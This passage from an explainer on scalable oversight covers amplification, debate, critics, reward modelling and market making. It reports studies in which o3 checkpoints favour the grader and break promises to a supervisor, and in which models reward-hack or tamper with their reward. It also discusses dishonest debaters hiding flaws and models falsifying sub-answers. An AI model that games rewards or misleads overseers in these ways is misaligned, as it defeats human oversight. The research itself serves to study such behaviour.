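Naming two opposed parties is essential because, in early trials that named only one, a model that learned the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing. A simple instruction could not have replaced the documents, since capable models often recognise a stated grader preference as a test.

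The team applied this to several checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law on three matters of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the gap changed much less.

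They then tested the model when honesty conflicted with success. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could not complete its task without that tool. The figures show how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

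Changing each checkpoint's belief about the grader roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by nearly 70. But the late checkpoint was the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look like the better model.

The measurement also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack. That version's grader gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less for a second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's judgement that this model had learned hacking less thoroughly.

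These results do not show how a finished o3 would behave, because safety training might change that. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL on tasks that a program can grade.

The amount and variety of RL may help explain the difference. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its mathematical toy model, reward-seeking that starts out very rare can come to dominate if the training is varied enough. Most arguments about how traits spread during RL are still qualitative. To help researchers test them, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures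 make a trait more common.

Training on a variety of tasks might favour reward-seeking. In 10,000 rounds of training on one task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward every time. If the same rounds are split equally among 100 tasks, each such trick can earn a reward at most 100 times, while working out what the grader wants can earn one in all 10,000 rounds.

Trying to do what the user wants also works on every task, so varied training can't separate it from reward-seeking as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. But each mistake by the grader gives reward-seeking an advantage. The experiments in *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* deliberately included such mistakes by training language models in four games with hidden loopholes, one of which let the models tamper with their own reward. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without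 being told to.

RL can also spread good behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI used it to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations, and the models improved on more than 80% of over 50 separate tests compared with models that had the same amount of other training. An informed overseer could give rewards like these. But the o3 results raise the worry that a model may behave well only while it believes somebody is rewarding it.

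### What a copy picks up from its source

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a very advanced model trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including one by Christiano and one by Hubinger and colleagues, and reject all six. Their conclusion is about models that copy people, but in pure supervised amplification M copies a team that is partly a model, and another model, H′, produces most of the examples.

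A model that learns from another model can pick up its traits as well as its skills, even when the training data seems unrelated to those traits. This is called subliminal learning. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies it with teachers that each favour a colour. Early in training, the students' preferences shifted in much the same way whatever the teacher's colour was. They diverged later, and a student whose teacher favoured one of four similar reds (red, crimson, scarlet and vermilion) could end up preferring a related shade instead. Inspecting the teacher may therefore not be enough to predict what the student will learn.

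Switching to reward does not avoid the problem. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* reports that hidden traits can also pass to a student through a judge's scores, even when the student writes only numbers or syllables. The effect varied widely between setups and could reverse during a single training run. A model judging a debate could pass on traits this way without either debater mentioning them.

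Copying can even produce reward-seeking. To check their method, Højmark and colleagues used supervised training to make one version of gpt-oss-120b that tried to please the grader, one that tried to please users and one that tried to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. If H consults a model that already seeks reward, some of that model's habits may appear in the answers that M learns to copy.

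## Mistakes the human cannot trace

The human can accept a wrong answer even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone. In amplification, small errors in the sub-answers add up. In debate, an argument can contain a flaw that both debaters know exists but neither can find.

### Thirty-two answers, each 99% reliable

Suppose H splits a question about a transit design into 32 sub-questions and needs all 32 answers to be right. M gets each one right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole answer is right is 0.99³², or about 72%. To raise it to 95%, M would have to get each sub-question right 99.84% of the time.

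H can correct independent errors by asking three copies of M each sub-question and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong only when at least two copies are wrong at once, which happens about 0.03% of the time, and the whole answer is then right 99% of the time. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) suggests similar redundancy for human judgements, such as rephrasing the question or asking several people.

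But copies of one model often make the same mistakes. The table shows how much a vote helps if some errors affect every copy that answers a sub-question.

| Share of errors that all copies make together | Whole answer right, one copy | Whole answer right, majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% |
| Half | 72% | 85% |
| All | 72% | 72% |

In the middle row, even a hundred copies would not get past 85%. Shared errors are also harder to notice, because the copies agree and H has no reason to look further.

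H can catch some of these mistakes by reaching the same answer in two ways, for example by estimating a construction cost from materials and labour and then from comparable projects. If the two figures disagree, H knows that something is wrong, but not where. If they agree, a mistake could still have affected both.

Deliberate errors are worse, because a model could bring about a particular result by falsifying only one of the 32 answers. It would still be 97% accurate, and its copies could give the same false answer in a vote. If H checked four answers at random, H would have a one in eight chance of checking the false one. Pure supervised amplification doesn't reward M for falsifying an answer, but M might do it anyway if it had picked up other aims in training.

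Some questions can be answered correctly even if M makes a few mistakes. If H asks whether most of 32 studies support a claim, and all of them do, M would have to misread at least 16 to change the answer. Chen and colleagues call a calculation robust if its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers it relies on are wrong.

### One flaw in a thousand steps

Barnes and Christiano found debate's version of the problem while people debated physics puzzles (*Debate update*, 2020). They chose judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could follow an argument but not solve the puzzle themselves. Even after the team changed the rules to deal with evasive debaters and ambiguous words, dishonest debaters could build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as the team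 could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

A debater can defend an answer by picking a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts this claim and also asserts that it implies the answer. The debater then defends each of those two assertions in the same way.

Their example from formal logic shows why this works. Alice defends a false statement, F. A, B and C are statements that neither debater can settle, each as likely to be true as false. X ⇒ Y means "if X, then Y" and is false only when X is true and Y is false.

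Alice argues for F in two parts, A and A ⇒ F. If A is false, she has made a mistake in the first part, and if A is true, she has made one in the second. She then supports each part with two further claims, which gives four steps in all. Exactly one of them is false:

| If the facts are | The only false step is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B ⇒ A |
| A false, B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A true, C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
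| A true, C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Both debaters know that F is false, so they know that one step must be wrong. To find out which, they would have to settle A and then B or C. After ten rounds of splitting, Alice has 1,024 steps, each 99.9% likely to be true. She doesn't have to hide the flaw, because she doesn't know where it is either. In the prime-counting game, by contrast, Bob could count the primes in each half and see which of Alice's totals was false.

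### Why Bob cannot win by pointing at a step

If Bob names one of the 1,024 steps at random, he will almost certainly pick a true one. The judge will check it, find nothing wrong, and side with Alice. Bob could instead tell the judge that some step must be wrong, although he can't say which. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument, so the judge must either accept the complaint and reject correct long arguments, or ignore it and accept obfuscated ones.

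Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knew its factors when they wrote. The honest debater proves that the test is reliable and reports its result. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but cannot tell which, because knowing that would help to factor the number. The dishonest debater replies that the proof about the test must also contain a mistake somewhere.

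They do not expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, it is probably sound, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists.

The physics arguments had no such obvious difference. Honest arguments were also long, with around 30 claims before the debaters had written out even half of the argument. The two sides disagreed by at most four percentage points on the steps the judge would have to decide. To favour the honest debater, the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. An expert who has solved many physics problems may sense that an argument takes the wrong approach, but this experience is hard to turn into steps a layperson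 can check.

The researchers concluded that people may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would reveal its flaws. Such an argument must be either short or robust enough to be wrong only if it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions have no argument of either kind. However, they had not systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws, so their evidence that the flaws are hard to find comes mainly from the people who took part.

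### The same problem in amplification

A reply in the discussion under *Debate update* describes the equivalent in amplification: H splits a question into sub-questions that M doesn't know how to answer.

Suppose a number is the product of two large primes, and H wants to know whether it is prime. H divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,024 ranges and asks M whether each range contains a factor. M can't find the factor, so its best guess for each range is "no". That is correct for 1,023 ranges, or 99.9% of them, but H combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. If M had made independent errors at the same rate, all 1,024 answers would have been right 37% of the time. M's accuracy on sub-questions is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of the whole answer. According to the same reply, H can't always tell a tree like this from a good one without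 unpacking all of it.

In debate, a dishonest debater gains from finding a split that nobody can check. Pure supervised amplification avoids this incentive because H chooses the split and M gets no reward for a bad one. But it also has no opponent to warn H that the conclusion is false.

H could ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If M gave each range a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing a factor, H could add these up and see that there should be one factor somewhere. This works only if M's probabilities are accurate and H knows how to combine them.

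### Doubly-efficient debate

One way to prevent hidden flaws is to make Alice write out her whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses this idea in a form of debate that limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. In the simplest version with cross-examination, Alice follows a set of instructions, some of which call for human judgement, and writes down every step. Bob then points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, as in the protocol that saves the judge reading time.

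Bob can find any mistake by redoing the task. If the task takes T steps, an honest debater needs roughly T log T computing steps, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, because a false step fails the judge's check however cleverly the opponent chose it.

People often disagree, so a second version allows for varying human judgements. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the instructions are to leave out studies with clearly flawed methods. Alice excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

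Alice might still cheat by shading a million predictions, each by too little for the raters to detect. The theorem therefore requires that if every probability of a human "yes" shifts by at most ε, the probability of a final "yes" shifts by at most Kε, for some fixed K. The judge's work grows with K², so for a task of T steps, the method saves effort only if K is well below √T, which is 1,000 when T is a million. Even for K = 1, the published rules require millions of samples of the disputed step. That number stays fixed as tasks get longer, but it is far too large for practical use.

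The guarantee is that if people could check a complete written argument by reading all of it, an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation while the judge checks only a small part of the argument. In the version where judgements vary, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and taking the majority result of repeated debates makes the outcome more reliable.

The guarantee does not apply if the argument that people can judge is too long for the model to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can happen even when the model reaches its answer through a short calculation of its own. The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, and that these judgements vary at random but contain no systematic errors.

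### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow one path through a large argument. Bob, the estimator, now states how likely each claim is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, has to find a mistake in his estimates.

Alice first answers the question, and Bob gives his probability that the correct answer is "yes". Each round then has four steps:

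1. Alice says whether Bob's current estimate for the claim under discussion is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely every combination of true and false subclaims is.
3. These estimates imply a new probability for the claim that Alice split. If she correctly predicted whether it would be higher or lower than Bob's earlier estimate, she earns a reward in proportion to the difference between the two figures. If she got the direction wrong, she loses that amount.
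4. Alice picks one subclaim to split in the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob, the other debater, knows which. Bob can say that exactly one part is false and that each part is equally likely to be false. He therefore gives each part a 90% chance of being true and the whole claim a 0% chance.

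If Alice sends one part to the human judge and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is zero, and betting that 90% is too high does no better. Bob no longer loses for admitting that he can't locate the flaw, and Alice, who can't locate it either, can't profit from it.

The first guarantee protects against false answers. For any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who can keep her from earning more than a negligible average reward for wrong answers. His estimates don't have to be correct, as long as Alice can't tell them from the truth.

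"Moderately" depends on the number of subclaims, q, because Bob's work grows in proportion to q · 8^q. This is about 1,500 for three subclaims and about ten billion for ten, so Alice can introduce only a few at a time. The proof also builds Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers. Nobody can run it on a hard question, so ordinary training would have to find a suitable Bob another way.

The second guarantee is that an honest Alice can earn a reward against any Bob if she knows the answers to all the sub-questions in her argument and the argument is stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if the combined answer has at most a ρε chance of changing whenever each sub-answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong.

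For example, suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. Giving each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong could be enough to guarantee that the conclusion changes, so ρ is 4. For the 32 sub-answers that H needed earlier, ρ is 32, because a different one could be wrong each time.

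Stability matters because Bob can be dishonest too. If an argument depends on many subclaims, he can lower his estimate for each one slightly and make a true conclusion look improbable, while leaving Alice only tiny errors to exploit. When Alice has only unstable arguments, she can lose even though she is right. The method therefore rejects some true answers so that it does not reward false ones. Mathematical proofs are likely to be among them, since every line may matter, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check those instead.

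Stability also affects how much training is needed. The number of debates needed before the reward noticeably favours honesty grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is about 1,000 debates. If Bob challenged one of ten subclaims at random in each of five rounds of an ordinary debate, he would find a single hidden flaw on average once in about 100,000 debates.

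Three of the authors found an error in the original main theorem and corrected it in a July 2026 revision by changing the definition of stability. The corrected theorem concerns average rewards, so the judge may still reach the wrong verdict in a particular debate. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues separately requires developers to use the system only where some errors are tolerable.

### Questioning one model

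Debate theory usually assumes two equally able models, one of which tells the truth. Chen and colleagues consider this potentially unrealistic, and they ask when a judge can manage with one model. For robust calculations, they propose the following method:

1. The model carries out the task and records every question that calls for human judgement, along with the answer it used.
2. It sends the judge a cryptographic hash of the record, a short code that would reveal any later change.
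3. It proves, with a standard cryptographic technique, that its result follows from the recorded answers.
4. The judge picks entries at random and asks a person whether the answers are right.

If the result still holds when 1% of the answers are wrong, the judge checks 200 entries, even if the record contains a billion. When more than 1% are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss the errors is at most 13%, and repeating the checks reduces it further.

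If the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a fairly simple kind of formula, a single check at a random point will almost always expose a false formula, because two different formulas of this kind agree at only a few points. This may work better for databases than for human opinions, because a standard technique can extend a database into such a formula.

No method of this kind works for every task. If the result depends on every answer being right, as with the 32 sub-answers, the judge may have to check them all. Like the PSPACE proofs, these methods need a written procedure for the task. Chen and colleagues do not determine which real oversight tasks are robust, and leave that to future experiments.

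In their theory, human answers define what is correct. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) instead studies a person who does the checking and makes mistakes. Its main example is an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. The organiser lists all J requirements, such as that a speaker's two sessions must not overlap, and checks one at random in each round. The model has to point to the relevant records.

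If the organiser carries out a check correctly with probability c, a schedule with a conflict passes each round with probability at most

p = 1 − c/J.

Each check the schedule passes multiplies the evidence for it by 1/p. The organiser rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails, and accepts it when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the acceptable risk of approving a bad schedule. The risk stays at or below δ whatever strategy the model uses.

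The organiser may need a very large number of checks. If there are 100 requirements, each check is right 90% of the time, and the organiser accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad schedule, the schedule must pass 332 checks in a row. That is more work than going through the whole list three times. Each extra check also gives a good schedule another chance to fail by mistake. If the organiser gets each of 32 checks right 99% of the time, and the model always supplies the right records, the organiser will accept a good schedule at least about 72% of the time, the same figure as for H's 32 sub-answers.

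Small checks are still worthwhile if they are much easier than one large check. For multiplying two tables of numbers, Zhang and colleagues assume that a person who redoes the whole calculation makes an error about 6% of the time, so the risk of accepting a wrong result could be that high. Five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong result at least half the time when done correctly, lower that limit to about 3%. These error rates are assumptions, and nobody has yet tested the method with people.

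The organiser may also want to ask follow-up questions, which the model could steer towards harmless details. Zhang and colleagues keep their guarantee by reserving some rounds for random checks. If half the questions are follow-ups, the organiser needs about twice as many rounds as with random checks alone.

An opponent would save the judge much of this work. If it knows where a flaw is, it can lead the judge straight there, as in the prime-counting game. It can also bring up evidence that a single model leaves out. But if the opponent can't locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument either, its choice of which step to check is no better than the judge's random one, and it can add only its belief that the conclusion is false.

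## Designs that change one part at a time

Amplification and debate each specify who picks the sub-questions, what the model learns to do, and how much of an exchange each piece of feedback covers. A designer can start from either method and change just one of these choices. A question about computer code helps show how the resulting designs differ.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files but refuses any file outside the directory /safedir. The function it wrote checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". Suppose H wants to know whether this function has a security flaw. It has at least two. A file at /safedir-old/keys.txt passes the check because its path also starts with "/safedir", and a link placed inside /safedir can lead to a file anywhere on the computer.

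### Choosing between two answers

Approval-based amplification keeps H's consultation with M but changes what M learns from it. Christiano describes the usual version:

1. M produces two answers to the same question.
2. H asks M sub-questions that help to compare them.
3. H picks the better answer.
4. RL makes M more likely to give answers that H would pick.

Suppose M's first answer is that the function is secure because it checks the full path, and the second is that another directory's name could also start with /safedir. H asks whether /safedir-old/keys.txt would pass the check, and M answers yes. H then asks whether that file is inside /safedir, and M answers no, so H picks the second answer. H only has to test an attack that M has already suggested, whereas under pure supervised amplification H would have had to think of similar names, or of a sub-question that led M to them.

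M's replies to the sub-questions are trained in the same way, with M trying to give the reply H would prefer if the sub-question were the main question. Unlike a debater's statements, these replies don't have to support one side. Christiano considers this the main difference between the two methods, which he otherwise finds very similar. He thinks it matters less whether the human or the debaters lead the exchange, since H can always ask M what to ask next.

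H chooses between two competing answers, but neither includes a response to the other. If both answers are that the function is secure, H has to find the problem alone.

The main weakness is that training rewards M for misleading H. Hubinger adds that the damage may be hard to notice. Developers will see the problem if M's convincing but bad ideas fail quickly, but if the ideas take years to fail, approval-based training will look better than it is. M might also learn to make its internal workings harder to inspect. But a model with practice at giving people useful information could better help H inspect M for dangerous behaviour.

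### An opponent who asks the questions

Irving and colleagues instead suggest training amplification's questioner as an opponent. Given a question and the answerer's answer, it looks for sub-questions that will help the checker find inconsistencies. The answerer replies to the sub-questions, and the checker compares the replies with the original answer. Irving and colleagues don't specify a reward, but a simple rule would be to reward the questioner whenever the checker rejects the original answer.

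If the answerer calls the function secure, the questioner can ask whether /safedir-old/keys.txt passes the check and whether the file is inside /safedir. The replies, "yes" and "no", contradict the first answer. H never has to think of the directory, so the method no longer depends on a human finding good sub-questions. It also needs fewer levels, since the questioner can name a better holiday destination instead of halving the list.

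The answerer can still learn by copying the checker's final answers. A designer can therefore add an opponent without rewarding the answerer for being persuasive.

But the questioner may also benefit from the answerer's mistakes on sub-questions. If the answerer wrongly says that some outside file would pass a valid check, a correct original answer will look inconsistent. The checker can see that two replies conflict but may not know which is wrong. No model is assigned to defend the original answer, as a debater would.

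### Assistants for the evaluator

Recursive reward modelling trains models to help with evaluation. It builds on reward modelling, in which a reward model learns to predict a user's feedback on an agent's behaviour while the agent trains by RL to earn a high score from the reward model (Leike et al., 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*).

For tasks that the user can't evaluate alone, the method trains a series of agents, A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. The user trains A₁ on a task simple enough to judge without help. Each agent then helps the user evaluate the next one.

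Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so an assistant summarises the plot, checks the grammar and describes how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs, which makes the assistant easier to train than the agent that writes the novels. The method assumes that judging work is generally easier than doing it.

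Hubinger treats this as amplification with reward modelling in place of imitation. Unlike the approval signal in approval-based amplification, the reward can cover a long series of actions. An agent that repairs software could learn to spend an hour writing tests because they will help it later. But it is harder to confirm that such an agent is short-sighted. Hubinger also warns that if several agents have goals for the final result, they might compete to control it.

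The user has to make sure the assistants check everything that matters. If they check that a program works and is easy to read but ignore security, the next agent may produce insecure code whenever that earns a higher score. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

The reward model can also be wrong. In an Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues cite, researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its real game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes cause larger ones in the next. If developers could limit this growth, they could use the safety of each agent to argue that the next one is safe, as in a proof by induction.

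### Critics

A critique model, or critic, receives a question and an answer and describes what is wrong with the answer. H then decides whether the criticism is right. This resembles a debate in which Bob speaks once and doesn't have to defend an answer of his own. In amplification terms, H consults the model with one fixed sub-question, "What is wrong with this?"

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a critic purely by imitation. The same model learned several related tasks from human examples:

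| Task | The model receives | The model produces |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | A question | An answer |
| Detect flaws | A question and an answer | "Yes" or "no" |
| Criticise | A question and an answer | A description of a flaw |
| Check a criticism | A question, an answer and a criticism | "Yes" or "no" |
| Revise | A question, an answer and a criticism | A better answer |

Most of the questions were requests for a summary of one aspect of a text. In one example, the model described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the setting was actually a video game. The team collected its examples in rounds. People first wrote answers, then criticised answers from a model trained on the human-written ones, and later judged criticisms written by another model.

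People helped by the critic found about 50% more flaws. Larger models were better at criticising their own answers, even though the flaws in those answers were less obvious.

Training one model on all the tasks was meant to ensure that the critic knew whatever the answerer knew. But knowing about a flaw and explaining it turned out to be different skills. Saunders and colleagues measured the first with the model's probability of saying "yes" when asked whether an answer had a flaw:

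score = Pr(yes) / (Pr(yes) + Pr(no))

They compared how well this score and the model's written criticisms identified flawed answers, and found no clear sign that the criticisms were catching up as models grew. A critic could therefore suspect the file-opening function without telling H about /safedir-old, leaving H little to check. This is a form of the informed oversight problem, and it arises even though imitation gives the critic no reward for hiding anything.

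McAleese and colleagues used RL to train a critic for code, called CriticGPT. The reward needed a reliable way to tell whether a criticism was useful, so they began with bugs that people had planted:

1. Contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explain each bug.
2. They check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
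3. The contractors compare several criticisms of the altered code, including one based on their own explanation.
4. A reward model learns to predict their ratings.
5. RL trains the critic to earn high scores from the reward model.

CriticGPT's critique of the file-opening function quoted the faulty check, warned about links and similarly named directories, and recommended a safer function. H can confirm the flaw by trying one path, which is much easier than finding it.

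The planted bugs gave the raters something definite to look for. On unaltered code, raters agreed less often, and training on their comparisons produced worse critics. But people can plant only bugs they can think of, so the method gives the strongest feedback on flaws humans already understand, and the critic has to generalise to the rest.

CriticGPT's reward depended on human ratings of its criticisms, and it gained nothing from defeating ChatGPT. Even so, it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Longer criticisms caught more real bugs and also contained more false or trivial complaints. To control this, the researchers generated many criticisms and chose the one with the highest value of

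reward-model score + λ × number of quoted passages,

where a larger λ favours longer criticisms. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer false ones, so it was useful to have a person check its claims.

*Critique-RL* (2025) describes another difficulty with rewarding critics. In an early version of the method, a critic and an answering model trained through repeated exchanges. The critic's feedback became more helpful, but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones hardly improved, and training sometimes collapsed. The final method first trains the critic to tell right answers from wrong ones, then rewards helpfulness while trying to preserve that ability. An overseer needs both, because a critic that suggests sensible improvements to every program doesn't reveal which programs are unsafe.

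Recent critics also guide AI agents directly. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics first to copy criticisms from Claude Opus 4.6, then on pairs of better and worse criticisms. These critics helped six larger coding agents solve 5.6% to 16.0% more tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. A critic can be weaker than the agent it advises, although these critics learned from a strong model.

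Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic on records of people working with coding agents. Those people rarely gave explicit feedback, so the critic also learned to predict 24 features of the agents' behaviour visible in the records. Where reranking could make a difference, choosing among eight attempts by the critic's scores had a success rate 15.9 percentage points higher than choosing at random. The study measured the agents' success, which is easier to measure than whether a critic helps a person make better judgements.

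### Adding human statements to debate

Debate can also be made more like amplification. Irving and colleagues suggest training debaters to imitate statements written by people, as well as to win the judge's verdict. For example, a person might read the debate so far and write what one side should say next.

A target for each turn could be especially useful early in training, when neither debater argues well and it's hard to tell from a win which statements were good. But people can demonstrate only arguments that occur to them. Someone who has never heard of attacks that use links can't show a debater how to expose one, so the debater has to learn this by trying to win.

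Another variant gives feedback on each turn without asking people to write statements. At turn n, a new pair of debaters, Aliceₙ and Bobₙ, each make a statement, and the judge decides which is better. Alice₇ gains nothing by defending a false claim that Alice₂ made, since her score depends only on her own statement.

However, the judge's job becomes harder, because identifying which statements were mistakes is harder than seeing who won a whole debate. Games with many players are also harder to solve in theory than two-player zero-sum games, and most of the impressive results from self-play come from two-player games.

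### A judge who asks a model

In basic debate, the judge only reads the arguments. A judge could also consult a model before giving a verdict, for example by asking how Python compares two pieces of text. The debaters would still train to win, but the judge would be better informed.

It matters whether the consulted model has a side to defend. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measured how strongly different arrangements reward honesty. They had a model argue for the correct answer and, in a separate run, for the wrong one. If the judge gives the model's answer a probability of p₁ in the first case and p₀ in the second, the model's advantage from telling the truth is

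log p₁ − log p₀.

With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, the advantage is about 0.29. A negative number would mean that lying pays.

Debate gave honesty the largest advantage. Consultancy, in which the judge can question one model that argues for an assigned answer, did worse than letting the judge read a single argument without asking questions, and even worse than giving the judge no help. The researchers suggest that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. Their test was small, with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

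A judge who wants help should ask a model that isn't rewarded for winning the debate, such as an independent copy of the kind that amplification uses. If that model is a copy of the debaters, it may share their mistakes.

### Predicting where the human will end up

Market making replaces the two debaters with models that have different jobs. In *AI safety via market making*, Hubinger calls them M and Adv, short for "adversary". For a yes-or-no question, training works as follows:

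1. M predicts the probability, pₜ, that H will give to "yes" at the end.
2. Adv writes an argument intended to change M's prediction as much as possible.
3. M reads the argument and makes a new prediction, pₜ₊₁.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's prediction stops changing.
5. H reads all the arguments and states a final probability, p*.

M's loss for each prediction is

−p* log pₜ − (1 − p*) log(1 − pₜ),

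which is lowest when pₜ equals p*. Adv's reward for each argument is |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|, the size of the change it causes. The names come from financial markets: M sets a price, like a market maker, and Adv is like a trader who profits by moving it. After training, developers keep M and discard Adv.

Suppose M first predicts a 20% chance that H will find the file-opening function insecure. Adv points out that a link inside /safedir can point to any file. M's prediction rises to 95%, no other argument changes it, and H's final probability is also 95%. Adv earns 0.75. M's loss is about 1.54 for its first prediction and 0.20 for its second, so M learns to predict 95% immediately for similar code.

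This works only if Adv is short-sighted. A patient Adv could earn more by first mentioning /safedir-old, which raises the prediction to 90%. It could then say that no such directory exists on this computer, which lowers the prediction to 40%, and only then mention links, which raises it to 95%. These arguments would earn 0.70, 0.50 and 0.55, or 1.75 in total.

Adv can argue in either direction, whereas debaters defend particular answers, so Hubinger hopes M will learn what H would believe after hearing every relevant argument, not only those for the two most convincing positions. M gets no reward for persuading anybody, but it is still trained to predict a human belief. If people find a false argument more convincing than any reply, M learns to predict the false belief. One reader imagined an argument that persuades H to stop reading. M's prediction would then be stable even though H had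 never seen the evidence against it.

Another reader doubted that market making could match debate on long calculations. Suppose H wants the sum of 1,024 numbers but can add only two at a time. A debate can settle this in ten challenges, each halving the set of numbers in dispute, as in the prime-counting game. In market making, Adv has no opponent to challenge its totals, so H would have to see all 1,023 additions.

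Hubinger replied that Adv could quote M's predictions for the two halves, leaving H with one addition. The reader objected that H would then have to trust M on questions H can't check, and that mistakes could support each other. For example, M's prediction that 2 + 5 = 8 would justify the claim that 8 − 5 = 2, which would then justify the first prediction. Amplification can have this problem too if the sub-questions don't get simpler. In a debate, the opponent can point out a circular argument if it is short enough to show.

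The same reader also questioned whether training would settle on the truth. Suppose H wants to know how many coins in a very large set landed heads and can look at only a few. H counts the heads seen so far and assumes that half the remaining coins are heads, so every coin Adv reveals changes H's estimate by half a coin. If M always gave the correct total, Adv would earn nothing. Adv can do better by revealing coins at random, which prevents M from predicting what H will see. Hubinger answered that the kind of Adv he wants would ignore how its own habits affect M's predictions. He suggested inspecting the models to enforce this, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether it would work.

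*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested the exchange with existing language models. One copy of a model gave a probability and its reasons, and another tried to change that probability. The exchange stopped after ten judgements, or once the last three were within 0.2 of each other. For Qwen models, the final judgement was on average 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate than the first, depending on the dataset. GPT models gained less than 3 points on average and lost 1 point on questions about justice. Two open-weight GPT models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

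Gho and colleagues did not train the models for their roles, involved no humans, and assumed that both copies would argue in good faith. The first copy gave its own opinion rather than predicting someone else's. The results suggest that hearing objections can improve a model's judgement, but Hubinger's proposal depends on what Adv does after training that rewards it for changing M's prediction by any argument that works.

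### The designs side by side

In this table, "one step" means a single answer, criticism, statement or prediction.

| Design | Who picks the sub-questions or points | What each model learns to do | What feedback covers | Does any model earn a reward for opposing another? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure supervised amplification | H, or a model that copies H | M copies the answers of Amp(M) | One step | No |
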